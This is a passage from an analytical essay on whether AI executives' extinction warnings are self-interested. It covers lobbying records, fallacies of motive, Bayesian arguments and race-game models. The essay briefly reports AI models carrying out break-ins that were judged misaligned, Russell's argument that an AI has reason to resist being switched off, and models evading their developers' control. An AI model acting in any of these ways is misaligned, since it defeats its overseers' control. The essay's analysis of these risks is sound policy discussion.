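As evidence that independent experts are worried, Alexander cites the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which over half of the 1,580 researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad. Most were academics. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, and several people who left AI companies over the danger. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

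Some of these witnesses are less independent than Alexander suggests. Hinton worked at Google for a decade and began campaigning publicly as he left. Karpf objects that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to better reasoning, which he compares to Scientology. He thinks its members have talked one another into the same extreme beliefs. That may be true of some of the people who left the companies, but it hardly describes more than a thousand academics who happened to publish at AI conferences.

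This part of the reply rebuts the claim that companies invented the fear. It also rebuts much of the accusation about fund-raising, since a professor with a permanent post does not need donations to a safety charity. But it does not rebut Andreessen's argument. He expects to find plenty of sincere Baptists, and companies could still be exploiting their fear.

Alexander's second reason concerns the companies more directly. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate between Amodei, who then had no job in technology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei publicly worried about an arms race in which companies neglect safety. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker*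 that Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, in an email to Elon Musk that a lawsuit later made public, he wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The blog post shows that he did not make up the danger to sell ChatGPT, but he wrote it only three months before proposing to build the technology he had warned about.

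Early warnings also can't explain why company leaders became so much louder in September 2026. A person may believe something for thirteen years and still choose a profitable moment to say it more forcefully. Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei is lying about his beliefs, but it doesn't show how much business interests affect what he asks for and when.

The third reason is the weakest. Companies with dangerous products do usually play the danger down, and the warnings brought Anthropic trouble. Trump called talk of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and some of the public concluded that someone should shut the companies down. But people do pursue foolish plans, and using warnings to hold back competitors might not even be foolish. Karpf mentions the financial columnist Matt Levine's observation that "my technology might end the world" is a very good sales pitch. The record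 sale of shares shows at least that the warnings did not frighten investors away.

### Critics who accept that the fear is real

Many of the companies' best critics make arguments that do not depend on anyone lying. The antimonopoly writer Matt Stoller does think that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic", but his main complaint in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) is that companies that describe their own products as a threat to civilisation are asking to decide how the government should control them. They are doing so shortly before a sale of shares that will make many of their employees millionaires. Even if the companies' fears are sincere, people don't usually let the owners of a dangerous business, such as a chemical plant, write its safety code.

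Stoller also doubted that the companies had a sustainable business and thought they were probably not profitable, which would give them an urgent reason to want protection from cheap Chinese models. Karpf, writing within a week of Stoller, reported that Anthropic had just made a profit two quarters in a row, so its need for protection seems to have been less urgent than Stoller supposed.

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but doesn't think this entitles Amodei to be in charge. He notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and expects every proposal to change as soon as it gets in Anthropic's way. His main example is Amodei's plan to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills, a desk in the same office and a fifth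 of the pay will eventually apply for one. Bank supervisors avoid this, he argues, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose huge fines. He compares voluntary evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary evaluators. Karpf is less convincing when he writes that industry insiders don't want governments to regulate them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require audits and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei wrote it two months after Karpf's essays, and nobody yet knows how hard Anthropic will push for the law.

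Marcus complains that even sincere warnings have made the companies richer. According to Karpf, he also argues that if insiders think AI is out of control, that is all the more reason to slow it down or shut it down. He therefore treats the warnings as a reason to restrain the companies, whereas someone who objects to the motive behind the warnings would ignore them.

It is hard to tell how much the warnings have benefited AI companies commercially. Anthropic's revenue comes largely from selling models that write software, which businesses would want even if no one had warned of extinction. Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies under a chief executive who dismisses such warnings, and investors valued LeCun's new company at $3 billion without its making any. AI companies can evidently attract money without warnings, though warnings may have helped Anthropic in particular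 by making it look like the responsible choice.

Amodei openly agrees that caution can benefit a company. He writes that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". So when critics show that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts staff and customers, they are describing something Amodei intended. They still have to show that the company's conduct doesn't justify the reputation.

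On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build self-improving AI. They include Marcus and Pinker, as well as Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more specific charge from the center, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. That is close to what one would expect if the warnings were advertising, although the center itself believes that the product is dangerous.

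### Which laws the companies backed

A company's position on laws is a better test of its motives than its essays are, because laws can cost it money. The table shows where the two companies that warned most prominently in 2026 stood on several measures.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), safety duties for models that cost over $100 million to train | Asked for weaker enforcement, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
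| Proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| New federal safety law (2026) | Circulated a draft that would override some state laws | Called for regulation and independent testing |

The accusation of regulatory capture is hardest to reconcile with California's SB 1047. The bill would have applied only to extremely expensive models, so if large companies wanted to use fear to bring in rules, they had an opportunity. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Ng also opposed it, fearing it would harm open models, while Musk supported it even though it would have covered his own company. Anthropic's role was mixed. It lobbied to remove the state's power to sue companies before any harm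 had occurred, and the legislature largely agreed.

The record therefore gives little support to the idea that AI companies generally want strict rules to hold back small competitors, and more to the milder accusation that they favour regulation in principle but try to weaken specific rules.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, is good evidence for this milder version. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) calls the bill a bad joke and quotes Politico's account of when the government could block a model. It could do so only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

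Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the thresholds came directly from California law. This is true but a little misleading, because the California law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for, while the draft bill would use them to determine when the government may act. He also said that the bill would leave states in charge of matters such as child protection and whistleblowers, and that Anthropic would revise the parts that override state law.

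Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before it could block a model, relying on the assessment of an evaluator whom the company had probably chosen. He thinks that when a mistake might be irreversible, the government must be able to block the model first and argue about it afterwards. He concludes that Anthropic seems to be putting its business interests first.

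Even so, the draft would be a strange way to hold back competitors, because replacing state laws and making it hard to block a model would help OpenAI and Google at least as much as Anthropic. It looks more like an attempt by the industry to protect itself from the government, which is Stoller's complaint.

### What Anthropic's commitments have cost it

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, responded to the draft by asking what sort of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine things it had done in the past year that seemed inconsistent with its warnings, and Amodei replied with a list of his own. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

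Amodei's examples of sacrifices Anthropic has made include supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delaying the release of a model called Mythos, and adding safeguards against biological weapons strict enough to hinder legitimate users. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies based in China, supports limits on exporting chips there, and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Refusing Chinese customers loses revenue, for example, but support for chip controls also hampers Chinese competitors, so it can be read as self-interested.

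Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei said these were ordinary business from before he called for slower progress. That does not really answer the point, since he now describes racing to speed up AI research as dangerous.

Two other items on Calvin's list are more serious. One is a letter in which Anthropic played down an embarrassing failure, telling Congress that break-ins by its models were best understood as the result of a faulty setup, not misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its own published assessment judged the behaviour misaligned.

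The other concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more capable. Until February 2026 the policy committed the company to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, but the new version dropped that commitment. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, but a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. Karpf had predicted that the companies would abandon their promises once they became inconvenient.

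The lists suggest that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but not its lead. Amodei says as much, because he thinks Anthropic can influence other companies far more if it is ahead of them. In his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". We have not yet seen what Anthropic would do if it had to choose between safety and commercial advantage.

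### Who promotes the backlash

People who accuse AI companies of self-interest can have interests of their own. Sacks and Andreessen both invest in technology companies, and new rules could reduce the value of their holdings. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out how much of the hostility to AI warnings after Coxon's resignation came from people with ties to the industry.

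Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 Twitter posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and it has funded much AI safety work. Every line of attack became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

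Johnston traced a large part of the activity to an overlapping network with ties to the White House, the industry's political groups and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups. One of them, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with money from the firm and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In September 2026, OpenAI was calling for regulation while a group its president had helped to found was campaigning against it. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that AI companies are jointly using fear to bring in rules.

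Johnston's evidence shows who posted but not that anyone directed them. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September, and we would expect news that big to draw a sudden burst of replies with or without a campaign. Johnston also chose the accounts because they promoted the backlash, and his published figures don't include a similar count for accounts on the other side. Some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were left-wing critics who see the fear as industry hype.

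Johnston is not neutral either. He founded and runs The Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises, and he later signed the statement against Anthropic. But he acknowledges that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too.

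## What a speaker's motive shows about whether a warning is true

Suppose a leaked memo proved that the head of an AI company had warned of extinction only to raise the company's share price. This would settle the accusation of self-interest against that executive, but the motive objection would still depend on the inference that a warning deserves no weight if the speaker gains from it.

### Two fallacies and their limits

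An objector who rejects a warning because the speaker has an interest in people believing it commits what philosophers call the circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories pollute no more than the law allows. The studies serve the industrialists' interests but may still be sound.

The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, nor would losing donations over it make it right. Similarly, an employee's warning about AI isn't true just because the employee gave up shares to make it.

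But Klement thinks the origin of a belief often does matter. If someone sees a cat on a mat in good light, their belief that it is there is probably true, because eyesight is reliable. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right only half the time. Learning that a friend relied on one removes a reason to believe the friend's answer, but gives no reason to believe the opposite. A source would give such a reason only if it were wrong more often than right. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and considers them rare.

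Klement also analyses a form of argument common in the dispute about AI. In that dispute, the argument is that insiders at AI companies say they are frightened, the best explanation is that they have seen something frightening, and so there is probably something to fear. Replying that alarm helps to sell shares is not a fallacy, because it offers a rival explanation for what the insiders say. If that explanation is better, the argument from the insiders' fear fails, but other arguments for the danger are unaffected.

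Hitchcock (2006), in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy*, goes further and denies that the circumstantial ad hominem is a fallacy, because people who point out a speaker's interest seldom mean it as proof that the speaker is wrong. He describes a Canadian climate scientist who showed an audience a slide saying that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock asked, the scientist agreed that he had meant the slide as a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully. By this standard, it is reasonable to mention that Dario Amodei's company was preparing to sell shares when he called for slower progress. But it is a mistake to treat the share sale as a reason to stop worrying about AI, though Hitchcock thinks people rarely make this kind of mistake.

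### Testimony and evidence that others can check

A speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Futility Closet's *Making Cases* (2018) quotes Samuel Johnson's paraphrase of the chemist Robert Boyle, who compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which flies just as hard if a child shoots it. Thompson Rivers University's *Fallacies of relevance* explains that a defence lawyer may ask a witness whether she cheated on her taxes, because the court has to decide whether to believe her testimony and her honesty bears on that.

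Stuart Russell argues that an AI system has a reason to avoid being switched off. Anyone can look for a flaw in this argument, as Yann LeCun has done, and it would be no stronger or weaker if Russell owned a large stake in Anthropic. Some measurements can also be checked independently. For example, ARC Prize verified OpenAI's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI alone.

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for its estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, because the estimate comes from Anthropic's own models rating work that outsiders cannot see. Investors might well pay more for a company whose AI does its own research, so outsiders have a fair reason to give the estimate less weight.

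Many important claims about AI rest partly on evidence the public can check and partly on trust. For example, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version of METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress, so the public has to trust METR, which had to trust some of Anthropic's data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would prefer people to ignore the speakers. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that whether talk of danger is profitable doesn't affect whether the danger is real. That is true, but most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe. Yudkowsky recognised this difficulty in an earlier essay, *The Genetic Fallacy*. We can't search through all the positions that the chess computer Deep Blue does, he wrote, so we trust the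 move it recommends because we know how its program works. A voter listening to an AI executive is in much the same position and needs to know, among other things, the executive's motives.

### How much a warning should change an estimate

The value of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if the danger is serious than if it is not. In terms of odds, the rule is

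odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is serious ÷ chance of the warning if it is not).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious. An executive who has something to gain would warn with probability 0.9 if it is serious and 0.6 if it is not. The warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the danger is serious, and hearing it raises the listener's estimate from 50% to 60%. An employee who would have to give up valuable shares to speak up would warn with probability 0.10 if the danger is serious and 0.02 if it is not. That warning is five times as likely if the danger is serious, and hearing it would raise the estimate from 50% to 83%. The employee's warning is much better evidence, even though the employee is far less likely to speak up in either case.

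The executive's warning would deserve no weight only if the executive were exactly as likely to give it whether or not the danger was serious. The estimate would then stay at 50%. So even if the executive were completely cynical, that would not show that AI is safe.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can observe how often executives would warn about AI if it were harmless. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who begins at 1 in 1,000 reaches only about 1 in 200 after hearing the employee's warning.

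It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If two employees gave up their shares after reaching their conclusions independently, the odds would be 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if both had picked up the same argument from the same friends, the second employee's decision might add almost no evidence.

The 83% also applies only to an employee whom the listener picked in advance, whereas newspapers report on whichever employees resign. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff who decide separately, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in protest if the danger is serious and a 1 in 5,000 chance if it is not. The ratio for each person is still 5. But the chance that at least one of them resigns is 95% if the danger is serious and 45% if it is not, so news that somebody has resigned raises the estimate only to 68%.

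With 15,000 staff, somebody will almost certainly resign whether or not the danger is serious, so news of a resignation raises the estimate only to 51%. The number of resignations is more useful evidence, because we would expect about 15 if the danger is serious and 3 if it is not. Nobody knows the real rates for AI companies. The roughly 1,337 employees who asked the American government to help pace progress are too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics. But signing a request is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, and the head of Anthropic was asking for something similar.

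### Sceptics who have money at stake

Some of the best-known people who dismiss the danger also have a financial interest in AI. Jensen Huang sells the chips, LeCun runs an AI company, and Marc Andreessen and David Sacks invest in technology. Suppose an executive who would lose money from public alarm offers reassurance with probability 0.9 if the danger is not serious and 0.6 if it is. That reassurance lowers a 50% estimate that the danger is serious to 40%, as far as the other executive's warning raised it. Someone who ignores Amodei because of his shares should also ignore Huang, which leaves only the arguments to judge by.

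Sceptics' arguments should be judged the same way as Russell's. LeCun's formula about accumulating errors has held up badly, but for reasons unrelated to his investors. Reassurance also deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. If the director of an AI safety charity announced that the danger was small, for example, the charity would probably lose most of its donations.

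Interests are harder to allow for when people don't disclose them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, discuss a 2024 article whose seventeen authors wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policies. Five of them had undisclosed ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded firms that regulation might affect. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

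These ties are a good reason to check whether the standard is fair, but they do not show that it is wrong. Casper and colleagues make a separate argument against it, which readers can judge without knowing who owns shares in which companies. They argue that if governments wait for strong evidence of harm before they require companies to reveal anything, they may never get that evidence, because the companies hold much of it.

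### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, as Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Other industries have acted similarly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how asbestos companies hid research on the harm they caused, and argues that technology companies are already manipulating research on their own products. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the energy industry's internal documents recorded simulations that predicted harm from climate change.

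In all these cases the companies played the danger down, so a company that says its product might kill everyone does not fit the pattern. One could conclude that such a statement is like a confession, and is more believable because companies so rarely make one.

Kayser-Bril draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI companies talk about future catastrophes so that politicians will neglect present harms and let the companies regulate themselves, a strategy he says even the nuclear industry never tried. In 2013, he says, Elon Musk similarly promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to thwart California's plans for a high-speed railway. His main evidence is that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary American rules seconds later, and went on to push for a weaker AI Act.

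That sequence is suggestive, but politicians had other reasons to want a weaker law, including fear of falling behind the United States. The AI Act also lets the Commission fine the makers of general-purpose models, so if the warnings were a diversion, they only partly worked.

Under Kayser-Bril's theory, a warning could be evidence against the danger. A company with a dangerous product might keep quiet, as the cigarette makers did, while a company with a harmless one could safely boast about its power. Executives would then be anti-reliable in Klement's sense. If they would warn with probability 0.5 when the danger is serious and 0.7 when it is not, a warning would lower an initial 50% estimate of serious danger to 42%. That reduction would hardly justify ignoring the problem.

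AI companies follow the tobacco industry's pattern more closely when they talk about their own conduct. In its statements to Congress, Anthropic at first played down its models' break-ins. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when Sam Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but did not repeat his 2015 warning about superhuman AI. So the history of tobacco gives good reason to distrust a company's reassurances about a particular product or incident. It gives less reason to distrust general warnings about the technology, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explicitly declines to assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies.

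### Sincere error

An employee who gives up shares has shown sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, as Karpf thinks the Rationalists are. He says their jobs, fortunes and romantic relationships are all tied to their community, and that they pride themselves on reasoning better than everyone else. If he is right, a member who stopped believing in the danger might lose friends as well as a career, while one who resigned to warn others would win admiration.

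This objection is better than the charge of greed because it can explain warnings that cost the speaker money. If members of such a community had a 10% chance of resigning when the danger is serious and a 9% chance when it is not, a resignation would raise the estimated probability of serious danger only from 50% to 53%.

A close community can still be right. Epidemiologists share training, employers and friends, yet people listen to them about epidemics. Someone with no ties to the community or the industry may know too little to help. In 2023, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15%. She had no AI company to promote, but she is a lawyer, so her figure is weak evidence about how machines will behave.

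Professional culture can influence sceptics too. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers emphasised performance far more than ethical principles or users' rights. An engineer trained in that culture could honestly underestimate the danger without having any financial stake in AI. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Knowing everyone's financial interests would not show which experts are wrong.

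Labels such as "cult" and "shill" may influence people more than they realise. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to someone who recognises that it is irrelevant.

### Who should write the rules

Motives matter more when the speaker also has power to decide. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* gives the example of judges, who must withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, and adds that "arguments are not decisions." People can reject an interested party's argument, but they are bound by a judge's ruling. Amodei's stake in Anthropic is therefore a poor reason to ignore his argument for slowing AI down, though it is a good reason not to let him decide how fast AI is developed.

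Rules proposed by AI companies need scrutiny whether or not the companies' warnings are true. Companies that exaggerate the danger might write rules to keep out competitors, but if the danger is as great as they say, the same commercial pressures might lead them to write rules that are too weak. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends drawing on the industry's expertise while having third parties verify its claims. It also notes that weaker federal regulation overrode American states' efforts to act against tobacco, which is a reason to look closely at the similar provision in Anthropic's draft bill.

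Governments have conflicts of interest too. Sacks was a venture capitalist when he advised the White House on AI. Karpf favours strong regulation in principle but has little faith in the Trump administration to do the regulating. He would rather slow the industry by opposing new data centres, to allow time to rebuild a government that can regulate it.

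## The argument that competition makes AI impossible to halt

Even someone who accepts that AGI is close and that the people who warn about it are sincere can argue that nothing will stop companies and states from building it. People support this claim in four ways:

1. People sooner or later build every technology that they are able to build.
2. Each company or country has to continue because the others will.
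3. Nobody could check whether the others were keeping an agreement to stop.
4. As costs fall, too many people will have the means to build AGI for any agreement to cover them all.

These arguments need different answers. A perfect inspection system would let governments check on each other but would do nothing about a country that refused to sign an agreement. Two governments that trusted each other completely would still have to worry about someone else building AGI in secret.

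### Whether people build everything they can

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a careful version of the general claim, called the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability that a possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. The conjecture gives no date, so it could be true even if people held AGI back for three centuries.

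Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replies that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, from nuclear power to human cloning. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

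Competitive pressures are unusually strong in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on AI's expected success, a far larger stake than anyone had in mould. But the argument from competition already accounts for money and rivalry within one industry.

Grace also points out that a machine that kills its owner is worthless to them, so nobody has an economic reason to build one. People might still build one because they mistakenly believe it is safe, or because they accept a small chance of disaster for a large reward. Whether competition pushes them to do so depends on how they weigh that chance.

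### A game between two developers

Axios describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The employees who asked the American government to help pace AI progress acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing alone.

Whether the description is right depends on the payoffs. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each developer gets more by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

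The model can also include a catastrophe that would reduce each developer's payoff by 20, whoever caused it. Its probability is 0.10 if one developer races, 0.12 if both do, and zero if neither does. A developer that races alone expects 4 − 0.10 × 20 = 2. One that holds back while the other races expects 1 − 0.10 × 20 = −1. If both race, each expects 2 − 0.12 × 20 = −0.4. The table also gives the expected payoffs when the loss from a catastrophe is only 5.

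| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | No shared danger | Catastrophe costs 20 | Catastrophe costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Hold back | Race | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Race | Race | 2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

With a cost of 20, a developer does best to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2) and to race if its rival races (−0.4 against −1). Mutual restraint is then stable once both developers expect it, and so is a race, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 5 the dilemma returns, because racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

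With these payoffs, racing is always the better choice if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 10, and holding back is always better if the loss is more than 50. Between those figures, each developer should do whatever it expects the other to do. Grace reached a similar result with different numbers. In her "suicide race", building the technology is certain to destroy everyone, so nobody has a reason to build it even if a rival might. When she reduced the chance of destruction to 50%, the best choice was to do the same as the other player.

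Developers act on what they believe about the danger. If one of two developers rates the harm from a catastrophe at 20 and the other rates it at 5, the second will race regardless of what the first does. The first, knowing this, will race too. Persuading one developer of the danger is therefore not enough, and a single confident sceptic with the authority to decide can keep all the others racing.

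A developer's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. With a cost of 20, it does better by holding back if it sees at least a 37.5% chance that the rival will do the same. Convincing both sides that a race is inevitable can therefore cause one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and concludes that racing is not in a country's own interest.

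People who say "if we don't build it, they will" also assume that a second racer adds little to the danger. In the example, it raises the probability only from 0.10 to 0.12. If the probability rose above 0.15, a developer facing a racer would do better to hold back, because the added risk from racing would outweigh the gain. A second racer might well add that much risk if each company cuts its safety work to stay ahead of the other.

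The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all spoke in favour of slower progress in September 2026, but their companies continued development. Developers would behave this way if each thought the danger was serious but expected the others to race, or if they privately thought the danger was less serious.

### How careless the winner of a race would be

The two-player game treats the danger of racing as fixed, but developers can race more or less carefully. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully they would race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.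 The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

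*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Two bitter enemies with *μ* = 1 settle on a safety level of 0.5. They run a 50% risk of a disaster that neither of them wants.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
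|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous when the teams are hostile to each other and, in most cases, when there are more of them. It is safer when capability matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Surprisingly, it is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. A leading team has a strong reason to skimp on precautions if it can see a rival close behind, but it can be careful if it knows it is far ahead.

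The model is no evidence that a halt is impossible, because it gives no team the option of not building AI. It is more relevant to the inevitability objection's other factual premise, that nothing short of a halt would much reduce the danger. All the teams stay in the race in every row of the table, yet the risk ranges from zero to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust and sharing discoveries could lower enmity, and that encouraging teams to merge could reduce their number.

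### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose their level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change their development speed at any moment, from a pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g* between those extremes. There is no danger as long as the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capabilities and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

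The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would be as costly to racing companies as the changing rate they would actually face:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- Between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not.

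The lower cutoff is the profit growth each company gives up when both slow to the speed of safety research, and the upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down for a while against a determined racer earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing at once, which is enough to make it race even though both companies would prefer to pace.

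The same three patterns appeared in the simple game, but here they come from companies that care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Their model leads to a different conclusion about secrecy from that of *Racing to the precipice*. If companies can hide a new AI model for some time before releasing it, one of them can build up a lead before its rival notices and reacts. In the middle range, restraint may then survive only if the delay is short enough. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* cannot punish a cheat, so knowledge mostly shows them when cutting corners will benefit them. Real companies can respond to each other, so openness is more useful to them. This supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, which he calls the key to verifying any commitment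 to slow down.

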